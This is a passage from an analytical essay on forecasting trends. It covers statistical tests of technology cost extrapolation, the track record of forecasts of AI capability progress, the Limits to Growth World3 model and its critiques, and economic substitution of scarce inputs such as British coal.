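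The rule covers any change in a trend, including an acceleration. Growth in time horizons sped up around 2024, and Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, take the doubled pace that METR estimated at Anthropic as a sign of a second acceleration. Neither acceleration supports the sceptic's case, which requires a fairly large slowdown. If half of all changes were slowdowns, the 22% would fall to 11%, and some of those slowdowns would only return growth to its earlier pace.

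### Tests on the cost of technologies

Economists have a better way to study unexplained trends. They extrapolate many of them from past dates and count the errors. Most of this work concerns technology costs and compares a generalised Moore's law, under which cost falls by a constant percentage each year, with Wright's law, under which it falls by a constant percentage each time total production doubles.

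Béla Nagy and colleagues tested Wright's law, Moore's law and other formulas in 2013 on dozens of technologies. *Technological Parasitism* (2019) quotes their main result: Wright's law forecast best, with Moore's law close behind, and the square root of the logarithmic error grew linearly with the length of the forecast, typically by 2.5% a year. A later test, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), also found only a slight advantage for Wright's law. Forecasts from the two laws were usually wrong in the same direction and by similar amounts. Wright's law at least suggests a cause, since producers learn by producing, but its forecasts were only slightly more accurate.

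Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, went further and worked out how large the errors should be. They treat the logarithm of cost, y, as a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

Each year the logarithm moves by a steady amount μ, the drift, plus a random shock n. The shocks are permanent. After an unusually good year, the technology continues from its new position and does not fall back to an old trend line. Someone who estimates the drift from the last m yearly changes and forecasts τ years ahead should expect a squared error, measured in units of the variance of the shocks, of

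(m − 1)/(m − 3) · (τ + τ²/m)

The τ in the last bracket comes from new shocks, which accumulate. The τ²/m comes from the error in the estimated drift, which the forecast repeats every year. When the drift is estimated from five yearly changes, the typical error is about 1.5 times a typical yearly shock after one year, 4.5 times after five years and 14 times after twenty. With sixteen changes, the twenty-year error is half as large. Most of the error comes from the estimated drift once the forecast covers a longer period than the data. For a trend in AI that began in 2024, this happens after about three years.

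Farmer and Lafond checked this by forecasting costs from every possible past date, using the preceding six years of data, and comparing the forecasts with what happened. This gave 6,391 forecasts for 53 technologies, up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with time much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted, because a good or bad year tends to be followed by another like it. A version of the model that allows for this pattern fitted well. Beyond about 11 years, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast, though there is little data at that range.

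Farmer and Lafond's forecast for solar panels shows how uncertain even a very regular trend is. Prices had fallen to 82 cents per watt by 2013, dropping about 10% a year with a typical yearly shock of 15%. Those figures imply a central forecast of about 15 cents for 2030, with a typical error of nearly a factor of three in either direction. Farmer and Lafond estimated a roughly 5% chance that panels would be no cheaper in 2030 than in 2013.

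The sample makes extrapolation look somewhat more reliable than it is. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no significant improvement over their whole record, including nuclear power and crude oil. A technology whose costs fell for ten years and then rose for ten could fail that test and be dropped. Some of the remaining technologies did have clear breaks in trend, and the measured errors include the effects of those breaks. Still, the tests are better evidence about how far costs will stray from a continuing trend than about how often trends end.

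Most of the 53 technologies also improved much more slowly than AI has, by 2% to 12% a year, and the faster ones were less predictable. As a rough rule, a typical yearly shock put a fast-moving technology about nine months ahead of or behind its trend.

Forecasts for AI often leave out such shocks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined 38 tests into a single scale of capability and found that the best models had been rising along a roughly straight line. Extending the line to October 2028 gives a time horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. Uncertainty in the line's slope alone is enough to produce an interval that wide, so the interval leaves out shocks that accumulate along the way. Ho and colleagues do warn that their forecast ignores whatever is driving the trend.

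### Trends that outlasted the forecasts, and trends that stopped

Official forecasters have sometimes repeatedly predicted that a trend would level off, only for it to continue. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* cites the International Energy Agency's annual *World Energy Outlook*, which projected in edition after edition that yearly additions of solar power would flatten or even shrink. Each time, they kept growing. The agency describes its projections as scenarios based on stated policies, which partly excuses the error, but many readers used them as forecasts.

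The other example is the United Nations' projections for countries with falling birth rates. The UN repeatedly expected the decline to slow soon, but birth rates kept falling at about the same pace. The decline has to end at some point. According to the essay, it may have ended recently in South Korea, while birth rates in Colombia and Chile are still falling.

Alexander picked these cases because the forecasts failed, so we can't use them to estimate how often predicting a bend is a mistake. For processor clock speed, predicting a bend would have been right. Intel's 8086 chip ran at 5 megahertz in 1978 and its Pentium 4 reached 3.8 gigahertz in 2004, a doubling every 2.7 years. At that point the Lindy rule, counting from 1978, gave a 7% chance that the trend would end within two years, but it had just ended. Twenty years later the fastest desktop chips ran at about 6 gigahertz, while the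 old trend would have taken them past 600.

People who understood chips had expected clock speeds to stop rising so quickly, because faster clocks produced more heat than designers could remove. Intel's Pat Gelsinger warned in 2001 that chips on their existing path would soon give off as much heat per unit of area as a nuclear reactor. The number of transistors on a chip kept growing, and manufacturers used the extra ones to put several processors side by side. In 2004, extrapolating from the same chips would have predicted transistor counts well but clock speed wrongly by a factor of a hundred.

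### The record of AI forecasts

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people about threats to humanity. Some were experts in the relevant fields, and others were superforecasters, who had excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. By 2025 the institute could score 38 of the 172 questions. According to its report *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters had given the actual results on four AI benchmarks an average probability of 9.7%, and experts had given them 24.6%. In July 2025 an AI system performed at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%.

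The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million. The real figure was 0.01 million, so the forecasters who underestimated AI did not underestimate technology in general. Individual forecasters also did no better than two simple methods, assuming no change and extending the current trend. The institute points out that many questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities, for which these methods work well.

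Forecasters who already expected rapid progress predicted benchmark results more accurately. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scores forecasts from a survey of 421 people, half of whom expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) is the newest broad evaluation and covers the 18 months up to October 2026. It draws partly on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, in which the Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys experts, superforecasters and the public. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports one of the panel's recent rounds. The table gives median forecasts from these three sources.

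| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics), end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs), end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use), end of 2025 | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (security contests), end of 2025 | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
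| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 (experts, spring 2026) | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
| AI solves a major open mathematical problem (AI researchers, December 2024) | about 2054 | September 2026 |

The last row is the largest miss. More than a thousand AI researchers answered that survey, and their median date was about 28 years too late. The event came when OpenAI published its AI's computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. Later forecasts were not much better. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. Todd, who was more bullish than most of the panel, put the chance of a solution by the end of 2027 at 7%.

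In spring 2026, the panel's experts were still predicting that the trend would slow. Their median forecast for when a model would succeed 80% of the time on eight-hour software tasks was 2030. The best 80% horizon when they made the forecast was 1.5 hours, so even reaching eight hours on the first day of 2030 would imply a doubling time of more than 18 months, compared with about seven months for METR's long-run trend in the 50% horizon. Within three weeks, METR had published a measurement twice as high as the 1.5 hours the experts had started from.

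A few forecasters instead overestimated the pace of AI progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), two contributors to the *AI 2027* scenario, found that measurable progress in 2025 had gone at about 65% of the pace they had predicted. They raised that figure to about 75% in July 2026. They had predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. Todd found that the leaders of AI companies were also a little too optimistic, as what they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

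The failed predictions of a slowdown are weaker evidence that the next one will fail than their number suggests, because they are far from independent. Most come from the same few years, and many failed for the same reason. Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster growth since 2024 would last or fall back to the older rate, so Todd's own forecasts often ended up halfway between the two. Growth stayed on the faster path, so everyone who had hedged this way was wrong. A single surprise like this can make dozens of forecasts wrong at once. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, also found that the field has too few settled forecasts to check anyone's calibration properly.

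Forecasters did better on the wider economy. Most expected no large effect on output or employment by now, and Todd agrees that there has been none. Accuracy on AI benchmarks and other short-run questions is weak evidence of who is right about the larger danger. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between people's short-run accuracy and the probabilities they gave to long-run catastrophes.

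## Feedback with delay in the 1972 world model

Extending a trend, or applying the Lindy rule to it, requires no theory of why the quantity grows. *The Limits to Growth* tries to provide one. It assumes that population and industry cannot grow forever, and examines whether growth will end in a plateau or a collapse. It concludes that a collapse is probable, largely because people and nature respond to limits late. On this view, the harm a limit does depends on how fast the quantity is still growing when it reaches that limit.

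### How a late response leads to overshoot

In a feedback loop, a change in some quantity eventually affects that same quantity. Reinforcing feedback pushes the quantity further in the same direction. For example, more people have more children, who later have children of their own, and the population grows exponentially. In balancing feedback, the effects of a change counteract it. When more people live on the same land, each has less food, so more of them die and the population stops growing.

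A balancing loop that acts at once brings growth to a smooth halt. If the loop acts after a delay, the growing quantity can overshoot, or pass the level that its surroundings can sustain. The Club of Rome book gives the example of deer or goats without natural enemies, which often overgraze their range and ruin it.

Suppose a pasture can permanently feed K = 100 deer. With plenty of food the herd would grow by 50% a year, and growth slows in proportion as the pasture fills up. If food shortages affect births and deaths d years late, then

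x(t + 1) = x(t) · (1 + 0.5 · (1 − x(t − d)/K))

The table starts with a herd that has stood at 10 deer for a few years. In the last column, overgrazing also does lasting damage. Each year, every deer above the number the pasture can feed destroys enough grass to feed 0.3 deer. K falls as a result, and this also affects the herd two years late.

| Year | No delay | Two-year delay | Two-year delay and lasting damage |
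|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 29 | 30 | 30 |
| 6 | 64 | 82 | 82 |
| 9 | 91 | 137 | 137 |
| 10 | 95 | 134 | 134 |
| 12 | 99 | 95 | 86 |
| 14 | 100 | 73 | 28 |
| 16 | 100 | 82 | 8 |

Without a delay, the herd levels off at 100. With a two-year delay, the 82 deer in year 6 are still multiplying at the rate appropriate for the 44 deer in year 4. The herd peaks at 137, falls to 73, and settles at 100 after smaller swings. If overgrazing does lasting damage, the herd falls to 8, and by then the pasture can feed only 21.

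The last two columns are identical for the first ten years. Even a year after the peak, an observer could not tell from the deer count alone whether the herd would recover or collapse, and would have to look at the grass to find out.

### World3 and its standard run

World3 applies this kind of reasoning to the whole world. The method came from Jay Forrester, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). He had worked on automatic control and then used feedback to explain why companies swing between hiring and layoffs. Forrester sketched an initial model of the world on the flight home from a Club of Rome meeting in 1970, and a team under Dennis Meadows developed it into World3.

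The model has five sectors: population, agriculture, industry, nonrenewable resources and pollution. In *Computation and the Human Predicament* (American Scientist, 2012), Brian Hayes describes translating the program line by line and finding about 150 equations with more than 400 constants. Twelve of the equations track stocks, such as people or factories, and 21 describe flows, such as births or investment. The flows must account for every change in the stocks, so a population can change only through births and deaths. The remaining equations link the sectors and are not constrained in this way. For instance, life expectancy depends on food, health services, pollution and crowding. The modellers had to decide whether to add these four effects or multiply them, which can give very different results when one of them is close to zero. They chose to multiply them and kept the result between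 20 and 80 years.

Two reinforcing loops drive growth in the model. People have children, and factories produce equipment for more factories. Deaths and equipment wear counteract these loops. Many links between sectors include delays. When incomes rise, for example, families want fewer children, but the Club of Rome team thought this adjustment might take a generation or two.

For the standard run, which covers 1900 to 2100, the team assumed no great change in human values or in how the world economy works. In the run, the population grows from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 3.5 billion in 1970, when about 95% of the resources of 1900 are left. The team assumed that these would last 250 years at the 1970 rate of use, which they considered optimistic.

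After 1970, industry keeps growing and uses up resources ever faster. As mines run down, companies need more equipment to extract the same amount, which leaves less for new factories. Eventually investment no longer makes up for wear, and industry shrinks. Farms and hospitals have come to depend on industry for fertiliser, fuel and equipment, so they decline with it. The population keeps rising for a while because it includes many young people and family size adjusts slowly. Then a lack of food and medical care drives up the death rate, and the population falls.

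In another run the team doubled the resources. Simple arithmetic suggests that this would not help much. If use grows by 4% a year, a stock that would last 250 years at the initial rate of use lasts 60, and a stock twice that size lasts 76. In the model, industry grows larger than in the standard run, but it then pollutes more than the environment can absorb. Pollution shoots up, food production falls and the death rate rises abruptly. By the end of the run, the extra resources are nearly gone too.

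The team took this to show that removing one limit only lets growth continue until it reaches the next. But the evidence for the second collapse is much weaker than for the first. The book describes the link between pollution and life expectancy as almost totally unknown. The team drew several possible curves and chose one in which pollution at ten times the 1970 level has almost no effect on life expectancy, but at a hundred times it has a great effect. They reported that the choice made little difference to the model's general behaviour. That is plausible for the standard run, where resources run out first, but the curve presumably matters much more when pollution itself causes the collapse.

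### The disclaimers and the flat statements

The Club of Rome team said these runs were predictions only "in the most limited sense of the word". They left the vertical scales off their graphs, kept the years vague, and wrote that the exact timing of events had no meaning. They compared the model to a ball thrown straight up. Anyone can predict that it will slow down, stop and fall, without knowing how high it will go or when it will land.

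In the same chapter, though, the Club of Rome team wrote that without a major change of course, growth in both population and industry "will certainly stop within the next century". This is a confident prediction, although it doesn't contradict the disclaimers, because the team claimed only that growth would end. Hayes adds that the modellers used their results to guide policy. Forrester advised a congressional committee that the country should reduce investment in industry and food production to slow population growth. Such advice requires strong evidence, whether or not anyone calls the graphs predictions.

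The comparison with a ball also has a weakness. Without air resistance, a ball thrown at more than about 11 kilometres a second would leave the earth for good, so a different number can change the kind of outcome even though gravity stays the same. The team argued that the structure of World3's feedback loops determined the model's general behaviour, and that the exact constants affected only details such as timing. Other researchers could test this by changing the constants.

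### Small changes and a million runs

*Parameter sensitivity of the Limits to Growth world model* (Vermeulen and De Jongh, 1976) found that changing three constants by 10% each from 1975 on averted the population collapse. The constants were the capital that industry needs per unit of output, the share of industrial output that people consume, and the average lifetime of industrial capital.

A simple calculation shows how such small changes can matter so much. Industrial capital grows at the rate

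(share of output reinvested) / (capital per unit of yearly output) − 1 / (lifetime of capital)

Suppose people consume 43% of industrial output, farms and services receive 21%, and the other 36% goes into new industrial capital. Each unit of yearly output requires three units of capital, which last 14 years. Investment then adds 12% to capital each year and wear removes 7.1%, so capital grows by 4.9% a year. If people consume a tenth more, output requires a tenth more capital, and capital wears out a tenth sooner, growth falls to 9.6% − 7.9% = 1.7% a year. These three modest changes reduce the growth rate by two-thirds because it is a small difference between two larger numbers. If resource use grew at the same rate as capital, a supply that would last 250 years at the initial rate of use would last about 98 years instead of 53.

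In this calculation, slower growth only makes the stock run out later, which might explain a disagreement about the result. Herrington's *Update to limits to growth* reports that the Australian researcher Graham Turner repeated the changes in 2013 and confirmed that the model was sensitive to them, but still found overshoot and collapse.

Vermeulen and De Jongh had looked for the constants that mattered most. Heath, Stappenbelt and Ros (2019), in *Uncertainty analysis of the Limits to Growth model*, ran the model a million times with randomly varied inputs. They estimated the likely error in each input from the data behind the original model, or assumed a typical error of between 5% and 20% where there was too little data.

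The levels varied widely between runs. In 2030 the middle 90% of runs covered a range of 3.76 billion people, compared with a peak population of about 7 billion in the standard run. The typical spread reached about half the 1970 level for industrial output per head and 3.6 times the 1970 level for pollution. Yet more than 95% of the runs had almost the same shape as the standard run, with growth followed by decline. In two of a sample of 100 runs, the population rose slowly for the whole period.

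These findings are compatible with the earlier one. When many constants are wrong at random, some errors speed up growth and others slow it down, so they mostly cancel out. Vermeulen and De Jongh changed three influential constants together. If each had a typical error of 10%, and the errors were independent, all three would be at least 10% off in the direction of slower growth in only about one run in 250. But a government that wanted to slow industrial growth could deliberately push all three in that direction. The collapse is therefore robust to random errors in the data, but much less robust to deliberate efforts to prevent it.

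The million runs also use the same equations. Heath and colleagues point out that World3 has no separate sector for renewable resources, which makes some kind of collapse nearly certain. They also warn that lumping many things into single variables could cause larger errors than mistakes in the constants. These equations produce a collapse for almost any reasonable constants, but that is not evidence that they describe the world.

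### Comparisons with data

Defenders of World3 often argue that its runs have matched events. In *A Comparison of the Limits to Growth with Thirty Years of Reality* (2008), Turner found that data for 1970 to 2000 fitted the standard run much better than two alternatives, one that assumed many new technologies and another that added social changes that stabilised the world. Updates in 2012 and 2014 again favoured the standard run.

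Herrington repeated the exercise with data available in 2019 and the model's 2004 version, adding the run with doubled resources. That run still ends in collapse. In the technology run, the new technologies become too expensive, but this now causes only a moderate decline. The stabilised world avoids that decline. For each of ten variables, Herrington identified the run closest to the data. To count, a run had to be within 20% of the latest level, within 50% of the change over the preceding five years, and within 20% on average since about 1990. If runs tied, all of them counted.

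*Update to Limits to Growth* (Branderhorst 2020), the thesis Herrington wrote under an earlier name, also applied the method to the 1972 version of the model. The table shows how often each run fitted best.

| Comparison | Standard run | Doubled resources | New technology | Stabilised world | No good fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turner (2014), 1972 model | 6 | not tested | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Branderhorst, 1972 model | 3 | not tested | 4 | 1 | 2 |
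| Herrington, 2004 model | 4 | 6 | 7 | 3 | 2 |

With five more years of data, the standard run no longer fit best. Only one of the two runs that now fit best ends in collapse. Herrington explains that the runs diverge mainly after 2020, so the data could not yet separate them and a few more years might change the ranking. In both runs, growth stops within about a decade, which Herrington takes as a warning. But the data come from before the projected halt, so they give little direct support for it.

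The close match in levels is weaker evidence for the model than it looks. Where the data used different units from the model, Herrington scaled them to agree in 1990, the year to which the Club of Rome team had last adjusted the model, so the two had less than thirty years to diverge. The model did worse on recent changes, which are a harder test. In all four runs food per head was already falling, while the real figure was still rising. Herrington notes that percentage errors become very large when the real figure barely moves, but that does not explain why the model got the direction wrong.

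Heath and colleagues compared the 1972 standard run with data up to 2017. The real population was about 11% higher than in the model, and real industrial output per head was close to the model's but starting to exceed it. Far more resources remained than the model predicted. Resource depletion causes the industrial decline in the standard run, so the model was close on population and industrial output, which had not yet started to fall, but wrong about the depletion that was supposed to make them fall. Heath and colleagues add that an ordinary exponential would have fitted population and industry just as well.

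In 2023 Nebel, Kling and colleagues in Cologne adjusted the model itself to fit the data. For *Recalibration of limits to growth*, they selected 35 constants and eight data series. Their program tried up to 60 values for one constant at a time, kept whichever reduced the total error most, and repeated this until the improvements became negligible. The total error fell 18%, from 0.3318 for the standard run to 0.2719. The adjusted model still collapsed because of resource depletion, between 2024 and 2030.

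Some of the fitted constants are hard to believe. The time before pollution takes effect rose from 20 years to 116, and the time to develop land for cities and industry fell from ten years to about six months. The fraction of people in the labour force rose from 0.75 to 1.02, which would mean more workers than people of working age. Impossible values like this probably compensate for an error elsewhere in the model. The overall improvement came mostly from industry, pollution and services. For food and human welfare, the new fit was worse than the standard run.

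The most important constant for the question of collapse is the initial stock of resources, and the data did not determine it. When Nebel and colleagues started their search from the standard stock, the program ended slightly below it. When they started from double that stock, it ended between the standard and doubled values, with a slightly smaller error than the first search. The ceiling of an S-curve presents the same difficulty, because it hardly affects the data until growth begins to slow. Nebel and colleagues write that nobody can rely on the timing of the peak, and that the model's connections are valid only while the curves are rising. They expect a real collapse to change the relationships between people, industry and resources in ways the model does not cover.

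### Dates that can be checked

*The Limits to Growth* (1972) did not predict that resources would run out by 1990 or that the world would collapse by 2000, though people often say it did. Its second edition, *Beyond the Limits* (1992), can be criticized more fairly, because the economist William Nordhaus obtained the program from the team and reported the dates in its baseline run.

Nordhaus (1992) reports in *Lethal Model 2* that food per head in that run peaked in 1994 and then fell by 40% over three decades. Industrial output per head peaked around 2010 and then declined by about 4% a year. Herrington defends the books by saying that every turning point in their graphs comes after 2000, but that is wrong if Nordhaus's date for food is correct.

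Neither decline happened. Figures from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization put the world's food supply at roughly 2,700 calories per person a day in the mid-1990s and nearly 3,000 in 2021. A fall of 40% would have left about 1,600. The model counts a calorie of meat as about seven vegetable calories, and people now eat more meat than in the 1990s, so in the model's own units the rise was even larger. (Food is unevenly distributed, and the number of undernourished people began to rise again in the middle of the 2010s, but the prediction concerned the average.)

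Industrial output is harder to check, because it doesn't match any standard statistic and even Nordhaus was unsure what it meant. World manufacturing output per head, a reasonable substitute, was about a sixth higher in 2023 than in 2015. If it had peaked in 2010 and then fallen by 4% a year, it would have been about 40% below its peak by 2023.

A later predicted date for the collapse was also wrong. Turner (2014) argued that the standard run had the collapse starting in about 2015, and suggested that the economic troubles after the 2008 financial crisis might be connected to it. Quiggin (2015), in *Is global collapse imminent?*, disagreed and offered to concede in 2016 if Turner was right. Industrial output per head kept rising.

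The period Nebel and colleagues gave, 2024 to 2030, is not over. They saw early signs of a turn in the UN's Human Development Index, which fell after 2019, and in the death rate, which rose in 2020. Both changes coincided with the Covid-19 pandemic, which the model does not represent, and by 2023 the index was above its 2019 level. World output per head also grew in 2024 and 2025. This rules out a collapse in the first two years of the period but is little evidence about 2030.

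Missed dates don't count against the model if the team never meant the timing seriously, but then the model also loses most of the support it gets from matching the data before those dates. Someone who recalibrates the model after each missed peak and finds a new peak a few years ahead is in the same position as the sceptic who keeps refitting an S-curve.

### What critics and defenders disagree about

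The model's critics raised different objections. Researchers at the University of Sussex argued in their rebuttal, *Models of Doom* (1973), that the model gave people too little credit for inventing their way out of problems. Economists said it also gave too little weight to prices and substitutes. Vaclav Smil, who writes about energy and resources, dismissed the project as "an exercise in misinformation and obfuscation". Hayes accepts the book's message that growth has limits, but calls the model more a polemical tool than a scientific instrument. He objects that the team never worked out how uncertain its 400 constants were, and that social behaviour follows no laws as reliable as the physics in climate models. Showing that exponential growth must end also doesn't require a model with 150 equations.

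Defenders of the model have answered some of the criticism. The Sussex group also judged World3 inadequate by the standards of linear models. John Sterman, who teaches system dynamics at MIT, replied that this is the wrong test for a model built from feedback. Branderhorst points out that none of the prominent critics published a comparison of the model's runs with later data. Heath and colleagues have since supplied much of the missing uncertainty analysis.

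On technology, the team replied that they had tested very optimistic assumptions and that growth had still ended in decline. In the 2004 technology run, progress of 4% a year would cut pollution emissions by almost half between 2000 and 2040, which Herrington finds unrealistic given the trend in carbon dioxide emissions. But the decline in that run is moderate, with no collapse. The model therefore supports a weaker version of the Sussex group's claim, that enough new technology can turn a catastrophe into a slowdown.

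The Italian chemist Ugo Bardi offers a broader defence in *The Limits to Growth Revisited* (2011). As Nebel and colleagues summarise it, many early critics thought *The Limits to Growth* too pessimistic about farmland and minerals, but events and the slow progress of extraction technology have since proved them wrong. This goes too far for fossil fuels, which Jørgen Randers, who co-wrote the 1972 book, later acknowledged were more plentiful than the standard run assumed. Randers then expected pollution, especially greenhouse gases, to stop growth instead. He may be right, but the argument then depends on a run whose key curve was a guess, rather than the run with the better-understood mechanism.

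The Club of Rome team's best argument for a rough model was that the alternative is the mixture of hunches and incomplete information politicians already use, not perfect knowledge. Nobody can inspect a hunch, but the team wrote its assumptions down as equations, so later researchers could criticize them and find out what the collapse depends on. In the standard run, it depends on a stock of resources that nothing can replace and on people continuing to behave as they did in 1970 as the stock runs out.

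## Replacing scarce inputs: coal, metals and training data

Many economists thought World3's worst assumption was that nothing could replace its resources. When copper becomes expensive, companies can recycle old wire, switch to aluminium or glass fibre, or buy machines that waste less metal. Such changes can keep output growing while an input runs short, but only if they are easy enough, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution.

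### Easy and hard substitution

Suppose a factory uses machines and metal, and metal becomes 10% more expensive relative to machines. If the factory then uses about 10% less metal per machine, the elasticity of substitution between the two is one. If it can manage only 5% less, the elasticity is 0.5, and if it can manage 20% less, the elasticity is 2.

A common formula for the output Y from K machines and R units of metal is

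Y = (½ · K^ρ + ½ · R^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = 1 − 1/σ

where σ is the elasticity. At σ = 1 the formula becomes √(K · R). The table shows what happens when the factory keeps adding machines but gets no more metal, and, in the last row, when its metal also shrinks to a hundredth.

| Machines | Metal | Output, elasticity 0.5 | Output, elasticity 1 | Output, elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 |
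| 4 | 1 | 1.60 | 2 | 2.25 |
| 100 | 1 | 1.98 | 10 | 30.3 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 2.00 | 100 | 2,550 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 1 | 25.5 |

With an elasticity of 0.5, output can never exceed twice the amount of metal, however many machines the factory buys, so metal is an essential input. With an elasticity of 1, the factory still makes nothing without metal, but with enough machines it can make any amount of output from a tiny piece. With an elasticity of 2, it can do without metal.

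An essential input also takes up a growing share of the budget as it gets scarce. If the factory pays for each input according to what one more unit would add to output, then with 100 machines and one unit of metal it spends 99% of its money on metal when the elasticity is 0.5, 50% when it is 1, and 9% when it is 2. A rising share of spending on a scarce input is therefore a sign that substitution is hard.

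Substitution usually gets easier with time. The owner of a coal-fired power station can't switch to gas by next week, but a country can replace all its power stations in a few decades. A shortage can therefore do much less harm if it arrives in forty years rather than one.

### Nordhaus's growth model

Nordhaus wanted to show which assumptions produce the decline in the Club of Rome's models, and built a much smaller model to do it. Output depends on technology H, labour L, natural resources R, land T and capital K:

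Y = H · L^ω · R^λ · T^γ · K^δ

Each exponent is the percentage by which output rises when that input increases by 1%. He set the exponents at 0.6 for labour, 0.2 for capital, and 0.1 each for resources and land. Economists call this kind of formula Cobb–Douglas, and in it the elasticity of substitution between any two inputs is one.

The other assumptions resemble those of the Club of Rome team. Land is fixed, and capital grows in step with output. The population grows at a rate n. Each year people use up a fraction μ of the remaining resources, so the amount they can use shrinks at the rate μ. If technology never improves, income per head changes at the rate

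g = −[(1 − ω − δ)n + λμ] / (1 − δ)

This is always negative if the population is growing. With n at 1% and μ at 0.5% a year, income per head falls by 0.31% a year and halves in about 220 years. Doubling the initial stock of resources would raise income once, but income would then fall at the same rate. This is why Nordhaus was unimpressed by the Club of Rome's experiments with larger stocks.

Now let technology improve output by h per year. Income per head grows if

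h > (1 − ω − δ)n + λμ

With the same numbers, the right-hand side is 0.2 × 1% + 0.1 × 0.5%, or 0.25% a year. Productivity in developed countries has historically grown by 1% to 2% a year, four to eight times the rate needed to keep income steady. Most of the 0.25% comes from more people sharing the same land, and the shrinking supply of resources adds only 0.05%. Even if resource use had to shrink by 8% a year, productivity growth of 1% would be just enough.

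That comfortable margin depends on assuming an elasticity of one. If the elasticities are below one, the share of income going to the scarcest input rises towards 100%, and output eventually grows no faster than that input allows. The threshold for h then approaches n + μ, which is 1.5% a year with these numbers, in the middle of the historical range. So the same rates of depletion, population growth and progress can lead to steadily rising incomes or a slow decline, depending on how easily people can replace resources.

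Nordhaus accepted this. He wrote that critics would have gone too far if they had called the pessimistic outcome impossible, and that only evidence about the actual economy could settle the argument. He also conceded that "a price system can signal absolute scarcity but cannot prevent it." Using separate studies of fuels, minerals, land and pollution, he roughly estimated that limited resources would lower growth in income per head from 1.6% to 1.29% a year between 1980 and 2050. Half of that reduction came from the rising cost of energy. The estimate left out problems such as deforestation and plagues, for which he had no figures.

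Ecological economists, who treat the economy as part of the natural world, think some natural inputs have no substitute. Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen, whose 1971 book Nordhaus quotes at length, argued that all production disperses concentrated, ordered matter and energy, so natural resources limit how long humanity can last. On this view, later generations can't make ploughs from the iron used in a luxury car. Herman Daly later argued that nature and capital mostly work together and can't replace each other, since more boats don't help a fishing fleet that has run out of fish.

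Nordhaus replied to Georgescu-Roegen that his own estimate for fuels already covers the loss of useful energy, and that the sun keeps supplying more. Georgescu-Roegen himself had written that the earth's whole stock of resources was worth no more than a few days of sunlight. Daly's example is harder to answer, because it is right about fishing. But substitution is easier across a whole economy than within one industry, since people can eat something else and much of what a rich country produces is services that need little material.

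However, the Cobb–Douglas formula can't hold at the extremes, because it implies that enough capital could produce today's world output from a gram of ore. At some point the elasticity of substitution must fall below one. Data from an economy still far from that point are of little use in locating it, just as early growth on an S-curve is of little use in estimating its ceiling.

### Jevons and British coal

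In *The Coal Question* (1865), the economist William Stanley Jevons made a careful early argument that Britain would outgrow its coal supply, which he considered irreplaceable. British industry ran on coal, and the country used more of it than all other countries combined. Reliable figures began in 1854. Jevons compared that year with 1861, because trade was busy in both, and found growth of 3.7% a year, which he rounded down to 3.5%. At 3.5% a year, the 83.6 million tons of 1861 would become 2,607 million in 1961.

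Total use from 1861 to 1970 would be about 100 billion tons, while the geologist Edward Hull had estimated that Britain had 83 billion within 4,000 feet of the surface. Jevons saw that a better estimate of the stock would hardly matter. He thought that 50% more coal would delay the peak by perhaps a generation. At his growth rate, that much extra coal would delay exhaustion by only about 12 years.

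Jevons used the figure of 2,607 million tons for Britain's coal consumption in 1961 to show that growth at 3.5% a year could not last. Within a century, he argued, deeper mines would make coal expensive, industry would move to countries where it was still cheap, and Britain's rapid progress would end. So he rejected the premise that growth would continue, and the harm he feared came from the slowdown itself. A. W. Flux, who edited the 1906 edition of Jevons's *The Coal Question*, complained that two Royal Commissions had nevertheless treated his table of projections as a failed prophecy. By then growth had slowed to about 2% a year.

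British coal output peaked in 1913 at 287 million tons, according to the World Socialist Movement's *The Decline of Coal*. Growth at 3.5% would have taken it to 500 million. For 1961, a parliamentary answer in Hansard (1962) puts coal use in the United Kingdom at 190 million tons, or 7% of the figure in Jevons's table. (Jevons counted all the coal that miners raised, including exports, but by 1961 Britain exported very little.)

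Substitutes filled only about 3% of the gap between projected and actual coal use in 1961, though people often tell this story as a victory for them. Oil supplied the equivalent of 71 million tons of coal, and hydroelectric and nuclear power together supplied about 3 million. All fuels combined, including coal, came to 264 million tons, a tenth of the projection. The rest of the gap existed because Britain's demand for energy had grown by little more than 1% a year.

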